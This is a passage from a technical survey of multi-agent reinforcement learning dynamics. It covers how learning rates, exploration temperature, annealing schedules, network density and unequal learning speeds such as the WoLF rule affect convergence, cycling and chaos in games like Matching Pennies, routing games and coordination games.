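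Such values of η look absurdly large, but the step only has to be large relative to the costs. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied a large population of drivers with total traffic N. If a share x of them takes the first road, it costs (1 − b)Nx and the second costs bN(1 − x), so the costs are equal when x = b. Multiplicative weights then change x by

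x ← x/(x + (1 − x)exp(a(x − b))), with a = N ln(1/(1 − η))

One round multiplies a small deviation from b by 1 − ab(1 − b). With b = 0.5, this factor is −0.5 at a = 6, so the drivers overshoot but get closer each time. At a = 10 it is −1.5, and each overshoot is larger than the last. The equilibrium repels nearby states when

a > 2/(b(1 − b))

For b = 0.5, the threshold is a = 8. Every interior starting point leads to the equilibrium when a is at or below 8, and almost every one leads to a two-step cycle when a is higher. For b = 0.7, the threshold is about 9.5. Chotibut and colleagues proved that a large enough a produces Li–Yorke chaos whenever b differs from 0.5. The same formula covers both earlier two-agent examples, which correspond to a = 10 with b = 0.5 and a = 24 with b = 0.75.

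Even in the chaotic cases, the long-run average of x is exactly b. As in fictitious play, this average is misleading, because the drivers' average cost is much higher than at the equilibrium. With b = 0.5 and a = 10, it is about 50% higher, and it approaches twice the equilibrium cost as a grows.

With b = 0.5 and N = 1,000, η has to be below about 0.008. A programmer could lower η over time, for example as 1/√t in round t, but η would take more than 15,000 rounds to fall below that threshold. Chotibut and colleagues point out that if traffic also grows, the system may never leave the chaotic range.

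Two papers from 2026 make the dependence on scale more explicit. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* proves that learning with a large constant step is chaotic in a game with one congestible road and one fixed-cost road. Only the product of step size and cost matters, so doubling all costs has the same effect as doubling the step. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* considers two identical roads whose cost rises as the p-th power of traffic. As total traffic N grows, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/N^p to keep the effective step the same. With p = 4, doubling the traffic means dividing the learning rate by 16.

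A learning rate that is safe for one update rule may be unsafe for another. Palaiopanos and colleagues also studied a linear version of multiplicative weights, in which an agent multiplies each probability by 1 − η × cost. This is nearly the same as the exponential rule's multiplier, (1 − η)^cost, when η is small, but the two rules behave quite differently when η is large. Under the linear rule, every step lowers a quantity called the expected potential until the agents reach a fixed point. This holds in all congestion games, for any number of agents and any constant learning rates that keep the multipliers positive, including the rate of 1 − e^−10 that produced the two-step cycle under the exponential rule.

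*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extended the chaos result to a family of rules that minimize past costs plus a penalty on extreme choices, including the exponential version of multiplicative weights. With two identical roads, the threshold is a = 8 for that version and a = 16 for the rule that uses another common penalty, the log-barrier.

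They also found a case where staying below the threshold does not rule out chaos. For one choice of penalty, with b = 0.61 and a = 3.25, the equilibrium attracts nearby states because a is below the threshold of about 3.28, but the system is chaotic from other starting points. The condition for Matching Pennies has the same limitation, since it describes only small deviations from the equilibrium.

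How far these proofs apply to Q-learning depends on forgetting. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, added exponentially fading memory to a similar model and found that it can prevent chaos. The instability can also arise among non-identical agents. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that complex behaviour persists when agents have different learning rates or adapt their rates.

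### When no learning rate is small enough

In Matching Pennies and the road games, very small steps lead towards the equilibrium and only overshooting leads away from it, so a smaller learning rate solves the problem. In other cases, the path leads away from the equilibrium however small the steps are.

Goll and colleagues' stability calculation shows the difference. They describe the effect of one step on a small disturbance with a matrix, the Jacobian. Every term in it is either part of the identity matrix I or proportional to α, so it has the form I + αM, where M depends on the game, T and γ but not on α. If M has an eigenvalue u + iv, then one step multiplies the squared size of the corresponding disturbance by

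1 + 2αu + α²(u² + v²)

If u is negative, this is below 1 as long as α < −2u/(u² + v²). In Matching Pennies, u = −1 and v = ±1/T, which gives the limit derived above. If u is positive, every term after the 1 is positive, so the disturbance grows for every α above 0.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1, lowering α does not stabilize the equilibrium when γ is above the threshold discussed under the discount factor. At γ = 0.8, the matrix M calculated from Goll and colleagues' equations has a pair of eigenvalues of about 0.021 ± 0.169i. With α = 0.01, a small difference between the agents takes about 3,700 steps to go once around the equilibrium and roughly doubles on the way. With α = 0.001, it takes about 37,000 steps and still roughly doubles. At γ = 0.7, below the threshold, the real part u is about −0.018, and small disturbances die out in the averaged model for any α below about 0.8, so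 lowering α is mostly unnecessary.

Lowering α to calm an oscillating system can mislead a programmer, because the learning curves will look flatter but may show only a small part of a longer cycle. A fair comparison has to run ten times as long when α is ten times smaller.

*Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (Lovett and Fu, 2026) provides another example. Players choose positions on a line and share the resource at each point according to their influence there, which fades with distance. When influence reaches far, three players settle at the same position. At one shorter reach, gradient ascent, in which each player keeps moving in the direction that raises its payoff, led to cycles from 97% of 10,000 random starting points. Whether the shared position is stable depends on the players' reach, their number and the spread of the resource, but not on the learning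 rate. Independent Q-learners also oscillated at a reach where gradient ascent produced cycles, so the cycles are not specific to one algorithm.

### When a larger learning rate does better

A smaller α can even worsen results. Carissimo and colleagues simulated 100 Q-learners that repeatedly chose between three routes called up, down and cross. The Nash equilibrium is for all of them to take cross, which gives each a travel time of 2. If half go up and half go down, each needs only 1.5, but then any one agent would gain by switching to cross. The agents chose ε-greedily with ε fixed at 0.01, ignored future rewards, and updated only the route they had taken. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, with 40 runs per setting.

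The agents cycled at both high and low learning rates. Travel times fell suddenly as many agents left cross, then crept back up towards 2. At α = 0.7 the cycles were short, while at α = 0.01 they were long and included extended periods near the equilibrium. Average travel time was lowest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, although Carissimo and colleagues claim only that faster learning tends to help, because the exact values depend on the other settings. When the agents also learned about the routes they had not taken, at the same rate as about their own, the cycles could disappear altogether, but travel times got worse. In this game the moving target keeps the agents away from an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. (No single designer has a reason to keep α high, however: if everyone else used 0.6, one agent did best with about 0.01.)

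Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, found a similar advantage for fast learning in a public goods game with five agents. Contributing reduced an agent's payoff by 1 and gave every member of the group, including the contributor, a fixed benefit of 0.9 in one version and 1.1 in the other. The agents used Boltzmann choice at T = 0.5. Contributions after 500 rounds, averaged over 100 runs, were highest when α was large and γ was small. At these settings, agents contributed about 85% of the time even when the benefit was 0.9, where contributing always leaves an agent 0.1 worse off.

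That is far above the quantal response equilibrium of this game, where they would contribute with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.1/0.5)), or about 45%. The fast learners did better as a group because they had not learned the small advantage of defecting. Noise is a likely reason. An agent's own choice changes its reward by only 0.1, while each of the other four agents' choices changes it by 0.9. With a large α, a few rewards from rounds in which many others happened to contribute can largely determine an agent's estimate of the value of contributing.

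The comparison also favours large learning rates because the runs were short. If an agent with α = 0.001 takes each action half the time, its starting values lose only about a fifth of their weight in its estimates over 500 rounds. Its low contribution rate could mean that it had hardly begun to learn. Mintz and Fu note that a small α or a large γ may be better in other games.

Mintz and Fu's finding about α and γ comes from simulations of ordinary Q-learning, so it is not affected by Goll and colleagues' criticism of earlier models, which assume that an agent updates all its Q-values at once. The criticism does apply to Mintz and Fu's mathematical analysis of how temperatures evolve, which uses differential equations that make the same assumption and set γ to 0. In these equations, α only sets the speed of learning, so the equations could not have predicted that a larger α would raise contributions.

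## Exploration temperature and the number of learners

The temperature T sets how strongly an agent's policy reacts to its Q-values, and therefore how much one agent's learning moves another agent's target. A lower T requires a smaller learning rate in Matching Pennies, but a low T helps the agents settle in other games. The amount of exploration agents need also depends on how many of them interact.

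### What temperature does to a policy

Suppose an agent has two actions and chooses one of them with probability π. Under Boltzmann choice, a small change in the difference between its Q-values changes π by π(1 − π)/T times as much. This slope is steepest at a tie, where it equals 1/(4T). Temperature also determines how often the agent tries an action that looks worse:

| T | Slope at a tie | Average wait between tries of an action that looks worse by 1 |
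|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | about 22,000 steps |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 29 steps |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.7 steps |
| 10 | 0.025 | 2.1 steps |

At T = 0.1, a small update sharply changes the policy of an agent whose Q-values are nearly equal. Once the Q-values are 1 apart, the policy's slope with respect to the difference falls to about 0.0005, and a small update hardly changes the policy. The agent then rarely tries the lower-valued action, so its estimate for that action becomes outdated. Goll and colleagues found that such outdated estimates cause the oscillation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

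A high T avoids both problems, but it keeps the agents away from the Nash equilibrium. At T = 10, agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate almost half the time, and their random choices also make each other's rewards noisier.

### Losing an equilibrium and still settling

In a simple coordination game, two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If both choose at random with equal probability, A and B have the same expected reward, so the even mix is a quantal response equilibrium at every temperature T, but its stability depends on T.

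Let d be an agent's Q-value for A minus its Q-value for B, and suppose γ = 0 and both agents update both Q-values using average rewards. If the second agent's d is slightly above 0, it plays A with probability of about 1/2 + d/(4T). A then earns the first agent d/(2T) more than B. When both agents lean the same way by the same amount, each round therefore changes d as follows:

d ← (1 − α + α/(2T))d

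The lean grows if T is below 0.5 and dies out if T is above it. With α = 0.1, it grows by 2.5% a round at T = 0.4 and shrinks by 5% a round at T = 1. (If the agents lean in opposite directions, a small disagreement shrinks at any T, as long as α isn't too large.) Ordinary Q-learners have the same threshold in the averaged model, because near the even mix they update both actions equally often.

Below 0.5 the agents leave the even mix, but they do not wander or cycle. They settle on a convention in which both mostly play A or both mostly play B:

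| T | Probability of the favoured action | Share of rounds that match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 91% |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | above 99.9% |

At T = 0.3 the even mix is unstable, but the agents converge elsewhere and earn almost twice as much as they would at the even mix. An analyst who checked only the even mix might wrongly conclude that learning fails at this temperature.

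Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) proved a general result of this kind in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*. It covers weighted potential games, in which a single function changes in proportion to the change in an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. In the coordination game, this function is the shared reward. To this function they add each agent's temperature multiplied by its entropy, a measure of how random its policy is. They show that learning always increases this sum until the agents reach a quantal response equilibrium, so the agents cannot cycle. At high T the entropy dominates, and the sum has one peak at the even mix. Below T = 0.5 that peak splits into two, one for each convention.

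Their proof allows for any number of agents with different temperatures, but it uses the simultaneous-update model, which leaves out the lag caused by unequal updating.

### Sudden jumps as T changes

In the coordination game, the convention fades gradually as T rises towards 0.5. In other games an equilibrium can disappear abruptly. Leonardos and Piliouras studied a version of Stag Hunt, in which hunting a stag takes two agents but either can catch a hare alone:

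| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The equilibrium in which both agents hunt stag is better for them. But against a partner that chooses at random, hunting hare earns 1.75 on average and hunting stag earns 1.5. Hunting hare is therefore safer, and game theorists call the equilibrium in which both agents do so *risk-dominant*.

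Under the quantal response condition, two agents with the same temperature T can settle at an equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 0.85 when T = 0.36. At T = 0.37 that equilibrium no longer exists. In the only remaining equilibrium, each agent hunts stag with probability 0.02, and the average reward drops from about 2.5 to about 1.5. Lowering T again does not undo the change, because mutual hare-hunting is stable at low temperatures too.

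Leonardos and Piliouras found the same one-way transition when they raised exploration and then reduced it to zero. A large enough increase by one agent caused the transition, whatever the other did. They call such transitions catastrophes, after the branch of mathematics that describes abrupt changes, but the effect can be good or bad. In a game where the safer equilibrium is also the better one, a burst of exploration frees agents stuck on the worse one. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that, across games, the ratio between rewards with and without such a burst can be arbitrarily large or small.

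The outcome is harder to predict when the agents want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In the Battle of the Sexes, a standard game of this kind, Leonardos and Piliouras changed one agent's exploration schedule and kept the other's the same, and the pair ended at a different equilibrium. The final temperatures alone are therefore not enough to predict where the agents will end up.

### Lowering the temperature over time

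Many programmers start with a high T and lower it during learning, a practice called annealing. The agents try a wide range of actions early on and later concentrate on what works. With several learners, annealing also makes each agent's environment steadier, because the other agents act less randomly.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, tested a decaying exploration temperature on the coordination game with a reward of 10 for a match. If the agents kept choosing at random, each would learn a Q-value of 5 for both actions and have no reason to prefer either. Instead, they used Boltzmann exploration, with the temperature T starting at 16 and multiplied by 0.9 at each step. The agents coordinated within about 50 steps, and they settled on each of the two matching pairs of actions in about half of the 100 trials.

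With rewards ten times as large, the threshold for the even mix rises from T = 0.5 to T = 5. Under this schedule, T first falls below 5 after 12 steps, so no convention could have been stable before then. This fits Vidal and Durfee's view that exploration delayed the agents' improvement.

Claus and Boutilier also stated a convergence theorem for repeated games in which all agents receive the same reward. If learning rates shrink at the usual pace, every agent keeps trying every action, and the probability of exploring goes to zero, then the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches 1. They argue informally that leaving an equilibrium takes many exploratory moves in close succession, which becomes less and less likely, and that agents not at an equilibrium eventually find a better reply, as long as only one of them explores at a time.

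The theorem guarantees neither a good equilibrium nor fast convergence. Claus and Boutilier point out that annealing slows every later change of policy, because agents with a low T rarely try the action they should switch to. If the agents are several switches away from an equilibrium, each switch can take longer than the last. The learning rate is also falling, so each agent needs more and more evidence to correct its old estimates. Annealing reduces the moving-target problem mostly by stopping agents from changing their policies, and it does little to help an agent adapt when another agent changes its policy late.

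### Learning from partners who explore

Early exploration has another cost, because an agent learns the value of its actions against partners that are behaving randomly. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game shows how misleading this can be. Both agents receive the same reward:

| | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

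The best outcome is for both to play a. But against a partner that picks at random, the average payoff is −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. As Matignon and colleagues point out, the action with the best potential outcome has the lowest estimated value, and more data will not change that while the partner keeps exploring at random.

In Claus and Boutilier's run, which started at a temperature of 10,000, both agents first settled on c, for a reward of 5. One then discovered that b earned 6 against c, and later the other also switched to b, which raised the reward to 7. They stayed there, and reaching 11 would have required both to switch to a at once, since an agent that tried it alone would have received −30.

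Even a partner that already prefers a can make c look better by exploring too much. If the partner plays b and c with probability q each, the learner's average payoff is 11 − 52q for a and 5q for c, so c has the higher average once q exceeds about 0.19.

Matignon and colleagues tested how much the cooling schedule matters in the penalty game, another of Claus and Boutilier's games. Both agents receive 10 if they both play a or both play c, 2 if both play b, and −100 if one plays a and the other c. All other combinations earn 0. Each trial had 3,000 rounds and succeeded if the actions with the highest Q-values at the end formed one of the two best outcomes. The third column is an original calculation, explained below.

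| Starting T | Factor per round | Rounds with T between 25 and 0.4 | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 40 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 410 | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 820 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | 1,240 | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 350 | 73.4% |
| 500 | 0.995 | 820 | 85.3% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 820 | 84.8% |

Matignon and colleagues conclude that the schedule is hard to set and specific to the task. A stability calculation like the one for the coordination game suggests why these numbers arise. While exploration is high, both agents favour b and play a and c equally often. This mix is stable when T is above about 25. Between about 25 and 0.4 it is unstable, and any shared lean towards a or c grows until the agents agree on one of them. Below 0.4 the mix is stable again, and agents that still favour b continue to do so.

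The number of rounds a schedule spends between those temperatures closely matches how often it succeeds. The three schedules with a factor of 0.995 spend the same time there and succeed almost equally often, although their starting temperatures differ by a factor of 50. The slowest schedule does worse than the one before it because the trial ends while T is still about 12. The match is imperfect, since the schedule with 350 rounds in this range did better than the one with 410, and the calculation uses average rewards. Still, the pattern suggests that a programmer should cool slowly through the range where the agents' choices begin to depend on each other, and that time spent at much higher temperatures is mostly wasted.

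No schedule helped much in the climbing game. With the best settings that Matignon and colleagues found, ordinary Q-learners reached the best outcome in 16% of trials.

Partners' exploration becomes a bigger problem as the group grows. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them explores is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.05, this is about 10% for two agents, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. Twenty agents would each have to lower ε to about 0.005 to bring the probability back to 10%, which would make each agent's search ten times slower.

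Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to larger groups and retuned the settings by trial and error. With deterministic rewards, independent Q-learners found a best outcome in every trial with two to five agents. When one of the rewards was random, they succeeded in 100% of trials with two agents, 98% with three, 6% with four and 10% with five, even though the larger groups had up to eight times as many rounds. A plausible reason is that the agents could no longer tell random rewards from the effects of their partners' exploration.

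In Matignon and colleagues' largest test, 270 simulated actuators had to push an object across a surface. The best policies take about three steps. After 300 trials, ordinary Q-learners with ε = 0.0005 needed about 20 steps, and their policies were still unstable. The researchers attribute the instability partly to some agents' exploration, which ruined policies that others had already learned.

### Boltzmann and ε-greedy exploration

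The temperature thresholds above do not apply to ε-greedy agents. In the coordination game, Boltzmann agents at T = 1 never form a convention, but a convention between ε-greedy agents is stable for any ε below 1. If both agents prefer A, A earns each of them 1 − ε/2 on average and B earns ε/2, so A is better by 1 − ε.

The size of the rewards explains part of the contrast. Multiplying all rewards by ten turns T = 1 into an effective temperature of 0.1, which is low enough for a convention, but it makes no difference to ε-greedy agents. With M actions, ε-greedy choice also guarantees each action a probability of at least ε/M, however low its Q-value, as Geng and colleagues note. Boltzmann choice has no minimum probability that holds for all Q-values.

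In Matching Pennies, by contrast, Boltzmann agents have the advantage over ε-greedy agents. With ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent with unequal Q-values can play heads only with probability 0.95 or 0.05, not the equilibrium probability of 0.5. Whichever actions the two agents favour, one of them would gain by switching. This is consistent with the cycles that Rudd-Jones and colleagues saw at small positive values of ε. Boltzmann agents can play heads with probability 0.5, and they approach that probability if α is small enough for their temperature.

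In 2010, Michael Wunder, Michael Littman and Monica Babes classified the behaviour of ε-greedy Q-learners in two-player, two-action games. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* notes that they used methods for hybrid dynamical systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden switches, as ε-greedy learning does. Wunder and colleagues found that in some games resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, certain starting points lead to average rewards above those of the Nash equilibrium. Both the exploration rule and the starting Q-values can therefore change the outcome in the same game.

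### Chaos with more actions and more players

*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* proves that with two agents and two actions each, Boltzmann learning in the simultaneous-update model always settles if T is above 0. It also shows that above a critical temperature, all starting points lead to the same equilibrium. Chaos becomes possible with a third action.

Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed this in 2002 with rock-paper-scissors. A win was worth 1 and a loss −1. For a tie, each player received a fixed reward, which could differ between the two. When the game was zero-sum, so that one player's gain was always the other's loss, learning could follow regular or chaotic paths depending on the starting point. The agents did not gradually forget old rewards, which corresponds to T = 0.

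This zero-sum game is no longer chaotic when both agents explore. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* proves that the simultaneous-update model converges to a single equilibrium in every network of pairwise zero-sum games, with any number of agents, if every agent has a positive temperature. The temperatures can be arbitrarily low, but convergence slows as they fall. If only some agents explore, limit cycles can occur in some of these networks.

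To find out what happens in a typical complicated game, Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer (2013) studied two-player games with many actions and randomly drawn payoffs. Their learners have two parameters, memory loss (α) and intensity of choice (β), whose ratio acts as a temperature. Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024) describe the same model in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*. At each step, an agent keeps a fraction 1 − α of its old Q-value and adds the full reward, so the Q-value of an action that always earns R settles at R/α. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Because βR/α equals R/(α/β), the agent behaves like a Boltzmann learner with temperature T = α/β. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, for example, T is 0.5. Agents that forget quickly explore more because their Q-values never grow large enough for one action to dominate.

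In these random games, learning converges to a single equilibrium when T is high enough. What happens below the critical temperature depends on how far the players' interests agree. Chan and colleagues report the following pattern, which also appears in work by James Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) on games with more players:

| Players' payoffs | Behaviour below the critical temperature |
|---|---|
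| Tend to conflict | Chaos |
| Roughly unrelated | Occasional limit cycles |
| Tend to agree | Convergence to one of several equilibria |

The critical temperature rises with the number of players when T is scaled to the typical differences in reward between actions. Sanders and colleagues found that non-convergence becomes the norm as players are added. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) notes that learning in the Sanders study failed to converge with as few as five players when exploration was low.

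The critical temperature also rises as the players' interests become more aligned. When many players have identical payoffs, it is roughly twice as high as in zero-sum games. As in the two-action coordination game, cooperative agents need more exploration to have a single equilibrium. With less exploration they still converge, but their starting point determines which equilibrium they reach, whereas agents with conflicting interests may not converge.

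The chaos in competitive random games is consistent with the convergence theorem for zero-sum networks, because the theorem does not apply to these games. Their payoffs conflict but are usually not exactly zero-sum. With three or more players, the reward can also depend on everyone's actions at once in a way that no set of pairwise games can reproduce.

The problem of neglected actions also arises in games with very many actions. Chan and colleagues' theory predicts that when payoffs are unrelated or aligned, agents almost stop playing some of their actions, and the share they neglect stays constant as the number of actions grows. Above the critical temperature, this share is typically below 1%. Their model updates these actions anyway, but an ordinary Q-learner would get almost no new evidence about them.

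### How many neighbours an agent has

In the games that Sanders and colleagues studied, every player affects every other player. In many applications, such as robot swarms, an agent interacts only with its neighbours, and the designer can change the number of neighbours by adjusting the communication range. Leonte and colleagues therefore studied networks in which each agent plays the same two-player game with each of its neighbours, uses one policy against all of them, and adds up the rewards.

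They proved that the simultaneous-update model has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point if every agent's temperature satisfies

T > δ·ρ(G)

The factor δ measures how far the two players' interests agree. Each player's rewards form a matrix with that player's own actions as rows. One matrix is added to the transpose of the other, and δ is the largest factor by which this sum can stretch a vector. In a zero-sum game the sum is zero, so δ is 0 and any positive T is enough.

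The other factor, ρ(G), measures how densely the agents are connected. G is a matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for all other pairs, and ρ(G) is its largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue lies between the average and maximum number of neighbours per agent.

For the coordination game that pays 1 for a match, each player's reward matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum has twos on the diagonal, so δ is 2. With two agents ρ(G) is 1, and the condition asks for T above 2. The exact threshold is 0.5. Extending the earlier calculation to a network gives an exact threshold of ρ(G)/2, so the general condition is four times stricter than necessary for this game:

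| Network | ρ(G) | Exact threshold for T | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ring of any size above two | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| One central agent with 100 neighbours, no other links | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 agents, all linked | 9 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 200 agents, all linked | 199 | 99.5 | 398 |

A ring of a thousand agents needs no more exploration than a ring of ten, but adding links quickly raises the amount needed. Below the exact threshold, the agents still converge because this is a potential game, but they may settle on different conventions depending on where they start.

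The condition requires a much higher temperature in some games. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, δ is about 9.4, so two agents would need a temperature above that to meet it. Yet in the same model, the equilibrium is stable at every temperature. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not show that learning will be unstable.

Leonte and colleagues also derived upper bounds on ρ(G) for random networks, in which each possible link exists with a fixed probability. With 200 agents and a link probability of 0.05, an agent has about 10 neighbours on average, and their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that ρ(G) is below about 29. (The theorems that use these bounds leave out δ as printed, but it follows from the general condition that it should be included.)

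Leonte and colleagues simulated a version of Sato's rock-paper-scissors game with δ = 0.2. All 50 runs converged at some temperature below 2 even with more than 150 agents when the link probability was 0.05, but learning could fail with as few as 25 agents when it was 0.75. Across their experiments, sparse networks of up to 200 agents converged. They ran another 1,024 simulations with 200 agents divided into five communities of different densities, and the sparser communities settled at lower temperatures. Density also mattered in a game with different payoffs on each link, which the theorem does not cover.

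These simulated agents updated their estimates for every action at every step, using average rewards calculated from their neighbours' current policies. The results therefore show how density affects learning without sampling noise or neglected actions. Ordinary independent learners face both problems, and the experiments do not show how much more exploration they would need.

Density matters partly because each agent's rewards are summed over its neighbours. An agent with ten neighbours in the coordination game can earn up to 10 per round, so the same T represents less exploration relative to its rewards. If all agents had the same number of neighbours and received the average reward instead of the sum, the exact threshold would be 0.5 at any density. A designer who adds links to a network can therefore compensate by raising T or scaling down the rewards.

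## Agents that learn at different speeds or in turns

Programmers often give all agents the same learning rate, but the ratio between the agents' rates is also a parameter. If one agent learns much more slowly than another, the faster one learns against a target that hardly moves.

### A slow learner and a fast one

Maisonhaute and colleagues trace the idea of agents learning at different speeds to Vivek Borkar's 1997 work on pairs of processes that run on two timescales. Suppose agent 2 changes its policy very slowly. Over any short period, agent 1's effective environment is nearly stationary, so agent 1 can learn a near-best response before agent 2's policy has changed much. Agent 2 therefore always faces an opponent that has already adapted. Agent 2 acts like a leader and agent 1 like a follower, although agent 2 does not plan ahead and only responds to agent 1's current policy. Vidal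 and Durfee's matching game, in which one agent keeps its policy fixed, is the extreme case. David Leslie and Edmund Collins extended the idea in 2003 to any number of agents, each learning faster than the one before.

The classical proofs require the ratio of the slow agent's learning rate to the fast agent's to shrink towards zero. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) points out that these proofs do not cover agents whose rates are different but fixed. Rates of 1/k and 1/k^0.6 at step k meet the requirement. The fast agent then learns about 16 times as fast as the slow one after a thousand steps and 250 times as fast after a million. But by then the slow agent's rate is only a millionth, and the pair cannot settle until the slow agent does.

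Unequal speeds can also favour one agent, and the slow agent's starting policy can determine which. In a version of the Battle of the Sexes, two agents get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose A, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, and if both choose B, the rewards are reversed. Suppose the first agent learns slowly and starts by choosing each action half the time. The fast second agent earns 0.5 on average from A and 1 from B, so it switches to B, and the first agent gradually follows. If the slow agent had started by choosing A more than two-thirds of the time, the fast one would have switched to A, and the slow agent would have ended up with the higher reward.

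### How unequal the rates have to be

A programmer cannot work out from a requirement about limits which ratio of learning rates is enough, but can calculate one for small games. The two original calculations below extend the earlier stability conditions for Matching Pennies and the Prisoner's Dilemma to agents with different learning rates.

In Matching Pennies, with γ = 0 and both players updating both Q-values from average rewards, small deviations from the equilibrium die out if

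1/α₁ + 1/α₂ > 1 + 1/T²

At T = 0.1 the right-hand side is 101. If both players use α = 0.05, the left-hand side is 40 and deviations grow. Lowering one player's rate to 0.01 raises the left-hand side to 120, and the players settle. They would also settle if both used 0.01, so the rates don't have to differ in this game. But one slow player is enough, since the condition holds for every α₁ up to 1 if α₂ is below 0.01. Lowering α₂ further makes the players settle faster only up to a point. With α₁ = 0.05, deviations shrink by 0.5% a step when α₂ is 0.01, by 2.3% when it is 0.001, and by only 0.1% when it is 0.00001.

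In the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1 and γ = 0.8, lowering α for both agents does not stabilize the equilibrium, but making their learning rates unequal does. In Goll and colleagues' model with small learning rates, the equilibrium becomes stable once one agent learns about 2.6 times as fast as the other. The required ratio rises to about 7 at γ = 0.9 and about 14 at γ = 0.95. At these ratios, the slow agent changes its policy gradually enough for the fast agent's rarely updated estimate of the value of cooperation to keep up.

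This result covers only small disturbances and leaves out the randomness of real learners. If agents start far from the equilibrium, an estimate can still take tens of thousands of steps to recover, and a ratio of 2.6 may not be enough.

### Win or learn fast

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, proposed the "win or learn fast" (WoLF) rule, under which an agent learns slowly when it is winning and quickly when it is losing. They reasoned that when an agent is doing unusually well, the other agents are likely to change their policies soon.

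*Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (Bowling, 2003) sets out the theory in full. Each agent moves its action probabilities, without using Q-values, in the direction that raises its average reward. It does so at rate ℓ_min when it is winning and at a higher rate, ℓ_max, when it is losing. An agent is winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's current policy than an equilibrium policy would.

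Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies shows heads with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.7. The first earns 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 on average, while the equilibrium policy would earn 0, so the first player is winning and slowly raises its probability of heads, away from 0.5. The second player is losing and quickly lowers its own towards 0.5.

Bowling proved that two such agents converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game if the steps are infinitely small. In many of these games, the agents would converge whatever their learning rates. The rule matters in games like Matching Pennies, where agents with constant rates circle the equilibrium forever. In these games, an agent is winning exactly when its policy is moving away from the equilibrium, so it moves away slowly and returns quickly. Each full circle multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by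 (ℓ_min/ℓ_max)². If the losing rate is twice the winning rate, a quarter of the distance remains after one circle, or half if only one player uses the rule and the other keeps a constant rate.

A simpler test would compare what the agent earns with what it would earn if both players were at equilibrium. The two tests agree in zero-sum games with random equilibrium policies. In other games, an agent may earn little because of its opponent's behavior, even though its own policy is a good reply. The simpler test would then make the agent move quickly away from the equilibrium.

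The theorem assumes that an agent knows its own reward table, an equilibrium, and its opponent's current action probabilities, as Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) also point out in *AWESOME*. An independent learner knows none of these, so Bowling tested a practical version in which each agent learns Q-values and shifts its policy a small step towards the action with the highest Q-value. The agent counts as winning if its current policy looks better than the average of its past policies.

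No proof covers this version, but it did well in experiments. Over a million steps of Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the policies spiralled towards the equilibrium. Without the rule, the same algorithm learned at one rate whether winning or losing, and its policies kept circling. In a soccer game on a grid, Bowling trained agents for a million steps, froze their policies, and trained a challenger to beat each one. The WoLF agents lost less often than agents that always used either the fast rate or the slow one. Their advantage therefore came from when they slowed down, not just from a lower rate.

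In a three-player version of Matching Pennies, the agents failed to converge when the losing rate was twice the winning rate but converged when it was three times as high. Bowling attributes this to a longer delay before a player feels the effects of its own change, since they must pass through two other players. He suggests letting the ratio grow without limit, for example with a losing rate of 1/t^0.9 and a winning rate of 1/t, although that ratio is still only about 4 after a million steps.

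### Zero-sum games with several states

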